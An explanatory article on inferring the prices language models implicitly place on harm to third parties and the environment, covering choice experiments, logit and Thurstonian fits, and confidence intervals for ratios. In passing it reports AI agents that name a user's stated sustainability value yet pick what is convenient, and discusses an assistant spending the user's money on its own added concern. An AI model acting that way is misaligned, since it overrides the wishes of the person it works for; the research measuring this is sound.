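# Measuring the prices that language models implicitly put on harm to third parties and the environment

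## What is an implicit externality price?

An implicit externality price is the amount of money, time or comfort that an AI model's choices make its user give up to avoid one unit of harm to someone or something else. Large language models, which are programs trained on huge quantities of text, now work as assistants that book travel, compare products and run software for people. Many of these tasks have side effects: a flight emits carbon dioxide, and a tractor can run over a rabbit. When a model picks one option over another, its choice determines how much the user gives up to reduce the side effect, usually without anyone stating an amount. A researcher can infer this amount from enough such choices.

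Most of the vocabulary comes from economics. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people, animals or an environment outside the transaction. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (EPA, 2024) define it more narrowly, as a direct, unintentional and uncompensated effect on other individuals' well-being or other firms' profits. That definition covers people and companies, but some studies of language models also count harm to an animal in its own right. The broader definition is the useful one when the harmed animal has no owner, such as a wild opossum.

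User cost is whatever the person who gave the instruction gives up. EPA points out that the full cost of driving to the store includes the value of the time as well as the petrol. Likewise, when an assistant books the slower train, the user cost includes the value of the extra travel time as well as the fare.

Willingness to pay is the most that a chooser gives up to obtain a benefit or avoid a harm. People shopping for themselves spend their own money, but a model shopping as an assistant spends the user's. A high willingness to pay therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model is generous.

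An exchange rate is the number of units of one good or harm that a chooser treats as equal in value to one unit of another. Neither has to be money; a study can express the value of an animal in litres of fuel. When economists speak of the "value of a statistical life", they mean the rate at which people trade money against small changes in their risk of dying. Few people could state their own rate, but their choices imply one, such as when they pay more for a safer car.

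### A worked example

Suppose a user asks an assistant to arrange a delivery. One option costs $6 and emits 3 kg of carbon dioxide. Another costs $7 and emits 1 kg. The two options are otherwise identical.

The cleaner delivery costs $7 instead of $6 and saves 2 kg of emissions, which comes to 50 cents a kilogram, or $500 a tonne. An assistant's implicit price is above $500 a tonne if it chooses the $7 delivery and below $500 if it chooses the $6 one.

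One choice therefore gives only a bound. The $7 choice fits a price of $501 a tonne and also a price of $50,000. EPA describes the same limit in surveys that ask people to say yes or no to a named sum: each answer places willingness to pay within an interval, and a "yes" leaves the interval open at the top. The remedy is to ask again at a different cost. Here the emissions stay as they were and only the price of the cleaner delivery changes:

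| Price of the cleaner delivery | Extra cost per tonne avoided | The assistant takes | Its price is |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.10 | $50 | the cleaner delivery | above $50 |
| $6.40 | $200 | the cleaner delivery | above $200 |
| $6.60 | $300 | the $6 delivery | below $300 |
| $7.00 | $500 | the $6 delivery | below $500 |

Together the four choices put the price between $200 and $300 a tonne, and a fifth offer at $6.50 would halve that range. A real model may answer the same question differently on a second try, so researchers fit a curve to many choices and look for the cost at which the model chooses each option equally often.

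The calculation also depends heavily on the options being alike in every other way. People buy bottled water to avoid contaminated tap water, but EPA notes that it may also taste better, so an analyst who attributes the whole expense to safety gets the value wrong. Similarly, if the $7 delivery also came from a more reliable courier, the implied price would reflect reliability as well as carbon.

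### A price without a stored number

A model doesn't need to store a price internally for its choices to imply one. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) told models to pick a hotel room for a user from each of 240 pairs. They never asked what a harbour view was worth, but the picks of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro implied about HK$264 a night. This is not an externality price, because the user is the one who enjoys the view, but externality prices can be inferred from choices in the same way.

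*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a farm game in which the side effect is harm to animals. A model drives two tractors to bring in corn. When an animal blocks the route, the model can drive over it, which uses no extra fuel, or swerve, which uses a stated extra amount. Each decision goes to a fresh instance with no record of earlier encounters, so only the model's general disposition carries over. When the instructions listed moral conduct among the things that counted, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra ran over 0.4% of the animals. Its messages were much less consistent than its choices. One instance called a hay bale "safe to flatten", while another treated damage to one as something to avoid. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses "preference" in this behavioural sense, to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another,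 and so avoids the question of whether a model feels anything.

An assistant that ignores a harm puts a price of zero on it. It takes the $6 delivery whether the cleaner one costs $7 or $6.01, even though the extra cent works out to only $5 a tonne. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, came close to a zero price on the farm. It drove over 98.8% of the animals but steered around the rocks, which used up fuel and dented the tractor when hit.

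A price of zero can mean that the model never considered the harm, or that it did and declined to pay. Brazilek and colleagues compare their farm game with an earlier test, Travel Agent Compassion, in which a model books tickets and nothing in the request draws attention to the animals. Of the four models with results on both, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the travel test and worst on the farm game. Raising an unmentioned harm is evidently a different ability, or at least a different habit, from paying to avoid a visible one. Measuring willingness to pay requires a test that tells the model about both the harm and the cost of avoiding it.

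### Asking a model and watching it

A quicker method is to ask the model directly. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) asked 31 language models how many euros a tonne of carbon dioxide costs society, and how many it should cost. Such an answer is a stated price, and the model may not act on it. For example, the same model could say €100 a tonne and still choose the $7 delivery, which makes sense only at a much higher price per tonne.

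Economists have long made a similar distinction between stated and revealed preference. Revealed-preference methods infer values from what people do. In EPA's example, a visitor can choose a nearby recreation site with poor environmental quality or a better one farther away, and whether they make the longer trip gives information about how much the better environment is worth to them. Stated-preference methods use answers to hypothetical questions, so they can estimate values that don't show up in any market, such as the worth of a species to people who will never see it. But people's answers can differ systematically from what they pay when real money is involved.

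Researchers who study language models have borrowed these terms and changed the boundary between them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses "stated" for the values a model endorses in the abstract and "revealed" for its choices in a concrete scenario, even an imaginary one. Wang and colleagues call a preference revealed only if the model must then carry out what it chose, so a model that picks the longer of two alphabetising jobs has to do the alphabetising. By their standard, and by EPA's, a model that chooses an imaginary flight by picking its letter has only stated a preference.

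For an implicit price, the cruder distinction between figures the model stated and figures someone inferred from its choices matters most. Inferred figures also differ in how much was at stake in those choices. No one paid for a room in the hotel study, while the farm simulation did track fuel being used up.

### Money, time and progress

Studies put different things on the user's side of the trade, and the results come out in units that do not convert easily.

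The simplest case weighs harm against the user's money, as in the delivery example. Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, gave six models and 100 American crowdworkers a similar choice among four round trips from New York to Los Angeles. The cheapest flight cost $400 and emitted 450 kg of carbon dioxide. The cleanest emitted 410 kg and cost $400, $420 or $440, depending on the trial. At $420, choosing the cleanest flight over the cheapest means paying $500 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, the same rate as in the $7 delivery. At $440, it means paying $1,000 per tonne. When the cleanest flight cost extra, people chose it 28% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from zero to about half.

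Harm traded off against the user's time or comfort is harder to price, because someone must first decide what an hour is worth. The EPA tells its analysts to value people's recreational travel time at a third of the wage, but a model acting for a stranger has no such rule. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and Goethals, 2025) provides some of the missing values by measuring, in euros, how models price a user's extra walking, waiting, hunger and pain. Its questions involve no harm to anyone else, so its results are relevant to externalities only for converting the user's time and discomfort into money.

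Some choices look like this kind of trade but don't reveal a price. Arunasalam and colleagues also asked how to travel from New York to Boston. Every model recommended the train every time, compared with 60% of the crowdworkers. But the question gave no journey times, fares or emissions, so we can't tell what trade-off the models were making.

In the farm game, avoiding harm to animals competes with progress on an assigned task. The price is measured in fuel per animal, and the fuel has no dollar value. The sacrifice was also small, since most swerves used 2 units of fuel, a sample tractor started with 208, and no tractor ever ran out. GPT-5.6 Terra spared nearly every animal and was still the best harvester of the nine models. Using 2 units to spare a pig therefore shows only that a model's price for hitting the pig is at least 2 units, which is a low minimum.

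### Why one model's price matters

The $6 delivery adds 2 kg of carbon dioxide, which is trivial. But if one assistant handles a million such orders and makes the same choice each time, the difference is 2,000 tonnes. A million people deciding for themselves would make different choices, and a small change in anyone's attitude would affect few orders. When a single model decides them all, raising its implicit carbon price from $450 to $550 a tonne could change the choice on every order.

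Arunasalam and colleagues found this sort of uniformity in models from 2024. All six models always chose to buy batteries for $15 from a shop that does not sell customer data rather than for $12.50 from one that does, while 70% of people made that choice. The models disagreed about whether to buy a fruit basket for $50 from a farmers' market or $45 from a chain. Anthropic's Claude always chose the farmers' market, as did 76% of people, but the other five models did so at most 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues tested 20 newer models from ten providers and found broadly similar preferences about which questions to answer, with weaker agreement about longer work tasks. A single model's choices can also vary, since two of the six models in the flight study chose the cleanest flight only about half the time.

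### Three tests for the evidence

An inferred price is useful only if it predicts something beyond the choices it was inferred from. Economists have the same problem with survey valuations, which they check by asking the question again later and by testing whether the stated value rises with the quantity of the good. For language models, the evidence must pass three tests.

The prices must be consistent with one another. If an assistant takes the $7 delivery, which implies a price above $500 a tonne, but refuses to add $10 to a fare to save 40 kg, which implies a price below $250 a tonne, no single price fits both choices. The assistant should also be willing to pay more in total to avoid a larger harm.

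The price must be **stable** under changes that don't affect the trade itself, such as new wording or a different order of options. When Arunasalam and colleagues reordered the options in two of their tasks, all six models' choices shifted substantially.

An implicit price can be judged by how close it is to a public estimate. For carbon, that estimate is the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the damage done by one additional tonne. Kunkel and colleagues use the German Environment Agency's 2024 figure of €300. An assistant that always buys the cheapest option is perfectly consistent and stable, but its implicit price is zero, €300 below the agency's figure.

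## How does a set of choices become a price?

Researchers infer prices from choices in two main ways. They can vary only the user cost and find the level at which the model stops accepting offers, or they can vary several attributes at once and estimate how much each one affected the model's choices. Both methods calculate the price by division, and the result is unreliable when the divisor is close to zero.

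### Finding the switching point

Take the delivery again. The cleaner option saves 2 kg of carbon dioxide, and the researcher changes nothing except its surcharge. Suppose an assistant sees each surcharge 50 times:

| Surcharge | Times accepted, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| $0.10 | 49 |
| $0.30 | 44 |
| $0.50 | 25 |
| $0.70 | 6 |
| $0.90 | 1 |

The next step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives a probability of acceptance at every surcharge, including those nobody tried:

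probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + e^−(k − m × surcharge))

The curve fits these answers best when k is about 5 and m is about 10. It passes through 50% where k − m × surcharge equals zero, at a surcharge of 5 ÷ 10, or $0.50. This is the switching point, the user cost at which the assistant is equally likely to accept and to refuse. Paying 50 cents to avoid 2 kg comes to $250 a tonne.

The value of m measures how abruptly the assistant switches from accepting to refusing as the price rises. With k = 50 and m = 100, the switching point would still be 50 cents, but the assistant would accept about 99% of offers at 45 cents and refuse about 99% at 55 cents.

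Cedro and colleagues used this procedure to price a user's inconvenience, but the money went to the user as a reward for accepting it. They fixed the inconvenience, such as an hour's wait, and offered 100 rewards between €0.10 and €1,000. The rewards were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so there were as many offers between €0.10 and €1 as between €100 and €1,000. They put each offer to the model five times and fitted the curve to the yes and no answers. To estimate how precise the switching point was, they used a bootstrap, drawing 2,000 random resamples of the answers, refitting the curve to each and reporting the spread.

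The method assumes that a better offer never makes the model less willing to accept. This mostly held, but some models suddenly turned down round sums such as €10 or €100. A smooth curve hides these refusals, so the raw answers are worth plotting too.

A switching point also applies to only one amount of harm. An assistant that pays 50 cents to avoid 2 kg might not pay $50 to avoid 200 kg, so a researcher has to repeat the procedure for each amount.

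### Weighing several attributes at once

A cleaner trip may be slower as well as more expensive. A discrete choice model handles this by giving each option a score, called its utility, which adds up the option's attributes after multiplying each by a weight. Suppose an assistant's bookings imply these weights:

utility = −0.04 × dollars − 0.008 × kg of carbon dioxide − 0.02 × minutes

All three are negative because the assistant avoids cost, emissions and delay. Two trips would then score as follows:

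| | Cost | Carbon dioxide | Time | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster trip | $100 | 200 kg | 180 minutes | −9.20 |
| Cleaner trip | $110 | 120 kg | 200 minutes | −9.36 |

The faster trip is ahead by 0.16. The logit model, the most common discrete choice model, puts this gap into the same S-shaped curve as before. This gives 1 / (1 + e^−0.16) = 0.54, so the assistant picks the faster trip 54% of the time.

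Researchers use software to find the weights that would have made the observed choices most probable. Reusens and colleagues estimated their hotel values this way. Kireyev (2026) did the same for 28 language models in *PriceBench*, using 1,800 choices between two New York hotels and showing each choice in both orders.

The weights have no useful unit of their own, but dividing a weight by the dollar weight gives a price. A kilogram of carbon dioxide lowers utility by 0.008 and a dollar lowers it by 0.04, so the price of a kilogram is 0.008 ÷ 0.04 = $0.20, or $200 a tonne. A minute lowers utility by 0.02, so its price is 0.02 ÷ 0.04 = $0.50. Dividing the carbon weight by the time weight gives 0.008 ÷ 0.02 = 0.4 minutes, so the assistant would give up at most 24 seconds of the user's time to avoid a kilogram of carbon dioxide.

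Comparing the two trips confirms the arithmetic. The cleaner trip costs $10 more, takes 20 minutes longer (valued at $10), and saves 80 kg (valued at $16). It is therefore $4 worse overall, and multiplying that by 0.04 per dollar gives the gap of 0.16.

This method only works if the attributes vary independently. If every cleaner trip cost exactly $10 more for each 40 kg of emissions saved, nobody could tell whether an assistant that refused them put a lot of weight on cost or very little on emissions. Each time a hotel appeared, Kireyev drew a new price from its real range, so the same hotel was sometimes cheap and sometimes expensive.

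The price per kilogram is constant here only because each dollar lowers utility by the same amount. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) defines the price more generally as the change in utility from slightly more of an attribute, divided by the change in utility from slightly more cost. If a model responds to percentage differences in price, this price depends on how expensive the ticket is. A weight of −4 on the logarithm of cost works like −0.04 per dollar on a $100 ticket but only −0.01 per dollar on a $400 one, so the same assistant would pay $200 a tonne on the cheap ticket and $800 on the expensive one. Neither the constant-dollar form nor the logarithmic form is a safe default. Among the 21 models that clearly preferred lower prices, Kireyev found that each form fitted ten models better, with one tie. A price from a logarithmic fit therefore needs a stated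 price level, which is a $250 room for Kireyev's prices.

### Why the noise cancels

Two assistants can have the same priorities but differ in how reliably they act on them. Multiplying all three weights in the example by five widens the gap between the trips from 0.16 to 0.8, so the assistant picks the faster trip 69% of the time instead of 54%. The price of carbon is still $0.20 a kilogram, because it is the ratio of two weights (0.04 ÷ 0.2), and any number that multiplies both cancels out.

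Raw weights can't be compared between models, because a carbon weight five times as large may mean that a model gives carbon more importance or that it answers more consistently. Kireyev calls this consistency "decisiveness" and found that more capable models were more decisive, but that the rate at which a model traded money for quality was unrelated to its decisiveness.

A language model's temperature setting controls this noise directly. It determines how randomly the model picks its next token, the unit of text it produces. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that when a model answers with a single token, such as A or B, the usual sampling rule is mathematically the same as a logit model. Temperature divides every utility gap by the same number, so doubling the temperature halves all the weights and leaves every price unchanged. This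 result doesn't cover a model that writes out its reasoning first, because changing the temperature can then change the reasoning.

The main tests by Reusens and colleagues and by Kireyev used a temperature of zero, at which a model gives its top-scoring answer every time. The noise in their fits comes from differences between questions that their formula does not account for. Asking the same question 50 times at this setting adds almost no information, so the researcher needs many different questions.

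Too little noise in the choices is also a problem. When Reusens and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro that the user was a student travelling as cheaply as possible, it chose the cheaper room every time. No finite set of weights fits these choices best, because a larger weight on price always fits slightly better. The choices still give an upper bound on the value of each refused upgrade, because it was worth less to the model than it cost.

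### Putting an interval on a ratio

An estimated price needs a margin of error. Because the price is a ratio of two weights, that margin depends on how precisely the choices determine both. Suppose, ignoring the minus signs, that the carbon weight is 0.008 with a standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) of 0.001, and the price weight is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.005. Each standard error is then 12.5% of its weight.

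The usual approximation is the delta method, which treats the ratio as linear near the estimate. If the two errors are unrelated, the price has a standard error of √(12.5² + 12.5²) = 17.7%, or about $35 a tonne. The 95% interval therefore runs from $131 to $269.

Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, recommends an older method by the statistician Fieller. It tries out every candidate price in turn. If the true price were $0.30 a kilogram, then the carbon weight minus 0.30 times the price weight would be zero, and the candidate survives if the data can't rule that out. The interval is the set of survivors. With precise weights the two methods nearly agree, but they separate as the price weight becomes less certain:

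| Standard error of the price weight | Delta method, 95% | Fieller's method, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | $131 to $269 | $140 to $285 |
| 0.018 | $17 to $383 | $99 to $1,702 |
| 0.021 | −$12 to $412 | everything above $93, and everything below −$6,890 |

The estimate is $200 a tonne in every row. In the last row, the price weight is less than two standard errors from zero, so the data are consistent with an assistant that gives almost no weight to the user's money. Such an assistant would spend almost any amount to avoid a kilogram, so the interval has no upper limit. The interval also includes large negative prices because the data are consistent with an assistant that slightly prefers to pay more.

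Franz explains that an interval without an upper limit correctly reflects the uncertainty in the ratio. Any method that always returns finite limits, including the delta method and ordinary bootstraps, can miss the true ratio far more often than its stated 5%. In simulations, *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) found that delta-method intervals missed too often when the denominator was near zero, even in fairly large samples, though a simple bootstrap did better.

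Hess is more favourable to the delta method. Some researchers prefer to rewrite the choice model so that the price is itself an estimated parameter, because the standard error then comes straight from the fit. Hess shows that when the weights don't vary randomly from chooser to chooser, the rewritten model gives the same prices, and in large samples the same standard errors, as dividing afterwards and using the delta method. This is compatible with Franz's warning about samples in which the price weight could still be zero, because Hess's result concerns what happens as data accumulate. Hess advises against one common alternative, drawing thousands of random weights and taking the standard error from the resulting ratios, because some draws for the price weight will fall close to zero and produce enormous prices.

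For example, when Kireyev tested Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, with the standard descriptions, the implied value of one extra point of guest review score was $1,020 (standard error $216). When Kireyev moved the price to the top of each description, the value rose to $1,406 (standard error $493). It rose even though the review weight fell, from 3.25 to 2.57, because the price weight fell proportionally more, from 0.80 to 0.46. In a third format, the price weight was indistinguishable from zero, and Kireyev gave no dollar value.

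It is sensible to leave out ratios that are too unreliable to use. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024), a study of models acting as simulated customers, reports a price only if the price weight has the right sign and is at least two standard errors from zero. But Franz points out that the confidence intervals left after such filtering can contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level, so a study should also report how many ratios it dropped.

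If the harm barely affects a model's choices, the carbon weight is near zero and so is the price, with an ordinary interval around it. The calculation fails only when the model's choices barely depend on the user's money. The switching point, k divided by m, has the same weakness, because m is near zero when acceptance barely depends on the surcharge.

Repeated questions can also make an interval too narrow. Kireyev showed each pair of hotels four times with new prices, and four answers about the same two hotels provide less information than four answers about different ones. The study's bootstrap therefore resampled whole pairs (450 in total) instead of single answers.

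### Safeguards in the design

An uncertainty interval does not correct for a badly designed test. If the cleaner delivery is always listed first, a model that always picks the first option will seem willing to pay any price for it. Five of the 28 models Kireyev tested chose the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time, and Kireyev excluded them. All five were small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

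The remedy is to randomise the order or show every pair in both orders. Kireyev also added a constant to the utility formula to absorb any consistent preference for the first position. The constant may not capture the whole effect of position, because Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option could change the value a model attached to it. This rarely changed what a model chose unless the options were nearly tied, but at a switching point they are nearly tied by definition.

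A dominated option is worse than another option in at least one respect and better in none, such as a delivery that costs more and also emits more. Choosing one suggests that the model has misread the question. All four models in Mohammadi's study avoided the dominated option in all ten flight questions that contained one. But a model can also choose a dominated option after reading the numbers correctly, because it treats the scenario as implausible. Most of the models that Cedro and colleagues tested sometimes turned down free money, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes, and when asked why, they often replied that the offer looked suspicious.

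Checks that a model rejects an option that is worse in every way should be separate questions, because Buchanan and Foster found that adding a dominated third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two. Passing these checks also doesn't show what price a model puts on harm, since an assistant that values carbon at $1 a tonne and one that values it at $10,000 would both reject a delivery that is worse in every way.

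The range of amounts tested has to include the point where the model changes its choice. Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, refused to accept a moderately painful shock for the user at any reward up to €1,000, so we know only that its price was above that. Cedro and colleagues list an average price of €252.72 for this model, which counts the refusal as exactly €1,000. If their offers had stopped at €100, the average would have been about €28.

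For carbon, the range of prices tested must be very wide, because nobody knows beforehand whether a model's price is $10 or $10,000 a tonne. For a flight that saves 40 kg, that range requires surcharges from 40 cents to $400. Arunasalam and colleagues tested only two prices in their flight choices, $500 and $1,000 a tonne, so a model with a price of $200 would refuse both surcharges, as would a model with a price of zero.

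### When a new price changes the story

All these calculations assume that changing the surcharge changes nothing else. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, show that this assumption can fail in a way that has no equivalent in surveys of people. They asked GPT-4o mini to play a shopper and offered it 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the normal level. They also surveyed about 1,000 Americans. People bought less as the price rose, while the model's purchases first rose and then fell.

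The reason seems to be that the model filled in details the prompt left out. When Gui and Toubia asked it to supply those details, a higher price led it to assume that the shopper had paid more last time, that the rival brand was more expensive and that the product was further from its expiry date. These guesses are reasonable for a real shop, where prices go up for reasons, but in an experiment the researcher raises the price and everything else should stay the same. Changing a price in a questionnaire can't alter a human respondent's shopping history, but a simulated respondent gets a new history with every prompt.

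Stating the missing details in the prompt causes a different problem, because mentioning a detail can make it decisive. Once the prompt gave a price for the rival product, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the rival. Telling the model that the price had been drawn at random from a stated range worked better. This brought the predictions closer to the survey for every model tested, reducing the error by 1% to more than 60%, depending on the model.

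Gui and Toubia warn researchers who use models as stand-ins for human respondents that the standard practice of hiding an experiment's design from participants can produce misleading results when the participants are simulated. They don't reject simulation altogether. An implicit externality price is instead meant to describe the model's own choices, so it doesn't have to match any person's price. For example, a carbon price of $200 a tonne inferred from an assistant's bookings isn't evidence that travellers would pay $200.

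The model may still invent details that the prompt leaves out. If a cleaner flight costs $40 more, the model may assume it has a newer plane or better seats and pay for those. The prompt could say that the surcharge was set at random and buys nothing except lower emissions. Gui and Toubia tested their remedy on models that predict what shoppers do, so it may work less well for an assistant spending a user's money. It also tells the model that it is in an experiment, which could itself affect how much the model pays to avoid harm.

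### Whose concern is in the price?

Even a precise price does not show whose values it reflects. An assistant might book the cleaner trip because it thinks the user would want it, or because it gives the climate some weight regardless of what the user wants.

Let w be the weight the model assumes the user puts on the harm, L the extra weight the model itself adds, and a the weight it puts on the user's cost. The model compares (w + L) × harm avoided with a × extra cost and is indifferent when the two are equal. Its price, the extra cost per unit of harm avoided at that point, is therefore (w + L) / a.

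In the trip example, a is 0.04 and w + L is 0.008. One assistant could have w = 0.008 and L = 0, meaning it estimates that the user would pay $200 a tonne and adds nothing. Another could have w = 0.002 and L = 0.006, meaning it estimates that the user would pay $50 and adds $150 of its own. The two make the same choices with the same probabilities, so no number of further questions of the same kind would distinguish them. L can also be negative, if an assistant gives emissions less weight than it estimates a very environmentally minded user would.

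The difference matters to the user because the first assistant may have guessed wrong, and telling it what the user wants should correct it. The second would still overspend by the user's standards. The value of w is always partly a guess. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) points out that models never observe a user's true preferences and have to infer them from the prompt, earlier conversations, past behaviour and demographic details.

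#### Stating what the user would pay

One way to separate the two is to replace the guess with a fact. The prompt says, for example, that the user is willing to pay up to $50 a tonne to reduce emissions. If the model accepts this, w / a is $50, and whatever remains of the measured price is L / a. Repeating the test with several amounts is much more informative than using one. These three hypothetical assistants would respond as follows, in dollars per tonne:

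| The user would pay | Price if the assistant adds nothing | Price if it adds $150 | Price if it half believes the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $150 | $100 |
| $50 | $50 | $200 | $125 |
| $200 | $200 | $350 | $200 |

The assistant in the last column adds nothing of its own. It averages the amount the user states with its earlier guess of $200. Testing it only with a user who would pay $0 would wrongly suggest that it adds $100 of its own. Testing it with other amounts would reveal the mistake, because its price rises by only 50 cents for each extra dollar the user is willing to pay. The prices separate w from L cleanly only if they rise dollar for dollar with the amount the user would pay.

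Published experiments usually describe the user in words instead of amounts. In the shopping tests in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), agents were told that the user was on a tight budget or was willing to pay more for a better product. Such descriptions mainly change a. When Mohammadi described the simulated customer as price-conscious, the value that Google's Gemma 4 31B put on an hour of travel time fell from about $51 to $25. A similar description would also lower an implicit carbon price, but we would learn nothing about w or L from the drop.

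When a preference is stated in words, the model also has to decide how much money it is worth. "The user cares about the environment" doesn't settle whether to pay $20 more for a lower-emission flight. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models systematically failed to tell when a user's stated preferences determine an action and when they leave it open.

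A stated amount is better, but many people don't know their own. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared AI agents given a person's written instructions with agents given 13 of the person's past choices, and the past choices worked better overall. A researcher could show the assistant a record of bookings that imply a price of $50 a tonne. But a short record is consistent with many prices, so w would be less certain than with a stated amount.

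The model may also understand the instruction and fail to act on it. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) studied agents that operate websites for a user with stated values, such as sustainability. The agents named the value in their reasoning and looked for matching products, but in the end they tended to choose whatever was convenient and easy to justify. In the equation this would look like a negative L, but it would not show that the model disfavors the environment.

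Finally, the statement can change what it is supposed to hold constant, because a prompt saying that the user places no value on emissions still mentions emissions. Gui and Toubia's shoppers gave too much weight to a rival's price once the prompt mentioned it, and an assistant may likewise give carbon more weight of its own after reading about it.

#### Varying who pays

Another approach is to change whose money is spent. Suppose the surcharge comes out of the budget of the assistant's developer, and the prompt makes clear that the developer has no view on emissions. The user's willingness to pay is then no longer a reason to spend the money. If the model reasons this way, w drops out of the formula and the price becomes L / b, where b is the weight the model puts on the developer's dollars.

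The two prices can't be compared directly, because b is probably not equal to a. Suppose the assistant pays $200 a tonne with the user's money and $300 with the developer's. The second price may be higher because the model puts less weight on the developer's money, rather than because it cares more about carbon when it ignores the user. The researcher can measure the relative weights by offering choices between charging the user one amount and charging the developer another. If the assistant treats $1 of the user's money as equal to $2 of the developer's, then $300 of the developer's money is worth $150 of the user's. L / a is therefore $150, and the remaining $50 of the $200 is the concern that the model attributed to the user.

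Reusens and colleagues varied the payer in their hotel study, although not for this purpose. In one version, the user was on a business trip for a company that was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. This changed both the payer and the importance of comfort, so their separate effects are unknown. It also made some of the ratios very large. Gemini 3.1 Pro's value for access to the hotel club rose from about HK$850 to more than HK$92,000 a night, as happens when the price has almost no effect on a model's choices. An experiment on externalities would need a payer whose money still matters to someone.

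This approach assumes that the model sets the user's wishes aside when someone else pays, which may not be true. An assistant could keep choosing the cleaner trip with the developer's money because it expects this to please the user, and part of w would then be wrongly counted in L. Stating the user's valuation doesn't require this assumption, so similar values of L from both methods would be better evidence than either value alone.

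It is also unclear how far L is a property of the model itself. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model's displayed preferences may be those of the persona it has adopted, and treats the helpful assistant as the default persona that training produces. L measured under the usual assistant instructions describes that assistant, and the same model could put a different price on the same tonne when playing another role.

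## Can prices be read off a model's ranking of outcomes?

Prices can only partly be read off a model's ranking of outcomes. A ranking can show how much of one thing a model treats as equal to another, even for pairs it never had to choose between. But the published rankings don't compare a user's money with pollution, and the exchange rates they imply can change several-fold with the wording of the question.

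A utility ranking gives each outcome a numerical score, fitted so that differences between scores predict a model's pairwise choices. The methods in the previous section need a new experiment for every harm. With a ranking, a researcher could score a few hundred outcomes once and then calculate the price of any one in terms of any other. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) built such rankings for 23 language models.

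### From forced choices to scores

The outcomes are short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak." Mazeika and colleagues show the model two of them at a time, ask "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allow only the answers A and B. They ask each question ten times with the two outcomes in each order, and use the share of the 20 answers that favour an outcome as its probability of winning that comparison.

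Their 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, of which they asked about 8,965. They started with random pairs, then concentrated on outcomes with similar scores and few comparisons so far. This saves questions, because there is no need to ask 20 times about a pair where the model's preference is obvious. It also means that many of the questions are close calls, where the order of the options affects the answer most.

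In a close call between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) answered A whichever option was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when it must pick a letter. Averaging the two orders turns that habit into a 50–50 split, and the scores then predict the models' other choices much better. Averaging loses some information, since a model with a slight preference and a strong habit of answering A would also come out at 50–50.

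The next step is to fit a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome a mean score, μ, and a variance, σ², which describes how much the score fluctuates from one answer to the next. The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve very similar to the logistic one. Suppose cleaning up an oil spill has a mean of 0.9, receiving a kayak has a mean of 0.3, and each has a variance of 0.5. The variances sum to 1, so dividing the gap of 0.6 by √1 leaves it at 0.6. Φ(0.6) is 0.73, so the model picks the clean-up 73% of the time. If both variances were 0.08, it would pick the clean-up 93% of the time. The amount of noise can differ between outcomes here, while the logit model in the previous section gives every option the same amount.

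The fit estimates 1,000 numbers for 500 outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues test it on pairs they left out of the fitting. GPT-4o's scores predicted its preferred option in 92.0% of those pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. GPT-4o's answers therefore followed an order that a single list of scores can describe fairly well. The later section on consistency covers whether one model can have several such orders.

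### From scores to exchange rates

An exchange rate requires outcomes that come in different quantities, such as one goat saved, ten goats saved and a hundred goats saved. Each quantity gets its own score. Mazeika and colleagues then fit a curve through the scores for each good:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

N is the quantity and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope, a, measures how much the score rises as the quantity grows, and b is the score of a single unit. Goods whose scores the curve fits badly are left out.

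Suppose a model's curves are 0.5 × ln(N) + 0.2 for saving N goats and 0.5 × ln(N) + 1.0 for saving N dogs. One dog scores 1.0. The number of goats with the same score is the solution to 0.5 × ln(N) + 0.2 = 1.0, which gives ln(N) = 1.6, so N is about 5. The exchange rate is therefore about five goats to one dog, even though the model may never have been given a choice between five goats and one dog.

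The rate is constant here only because the two slopes are equal. If the slope for dogs were 0.4, one dog would still equal about 5 goats, but 100 dogs would equal only about 197 goats, or about 2 goats per dog. Starting from one goat, the same curves give a rate of 7.4 goats per dog. Mazeika and colleagues combine the comparisons in both directions into a single rate, which is convenient for a chart but doesn't show the quantities at which the rate applies.

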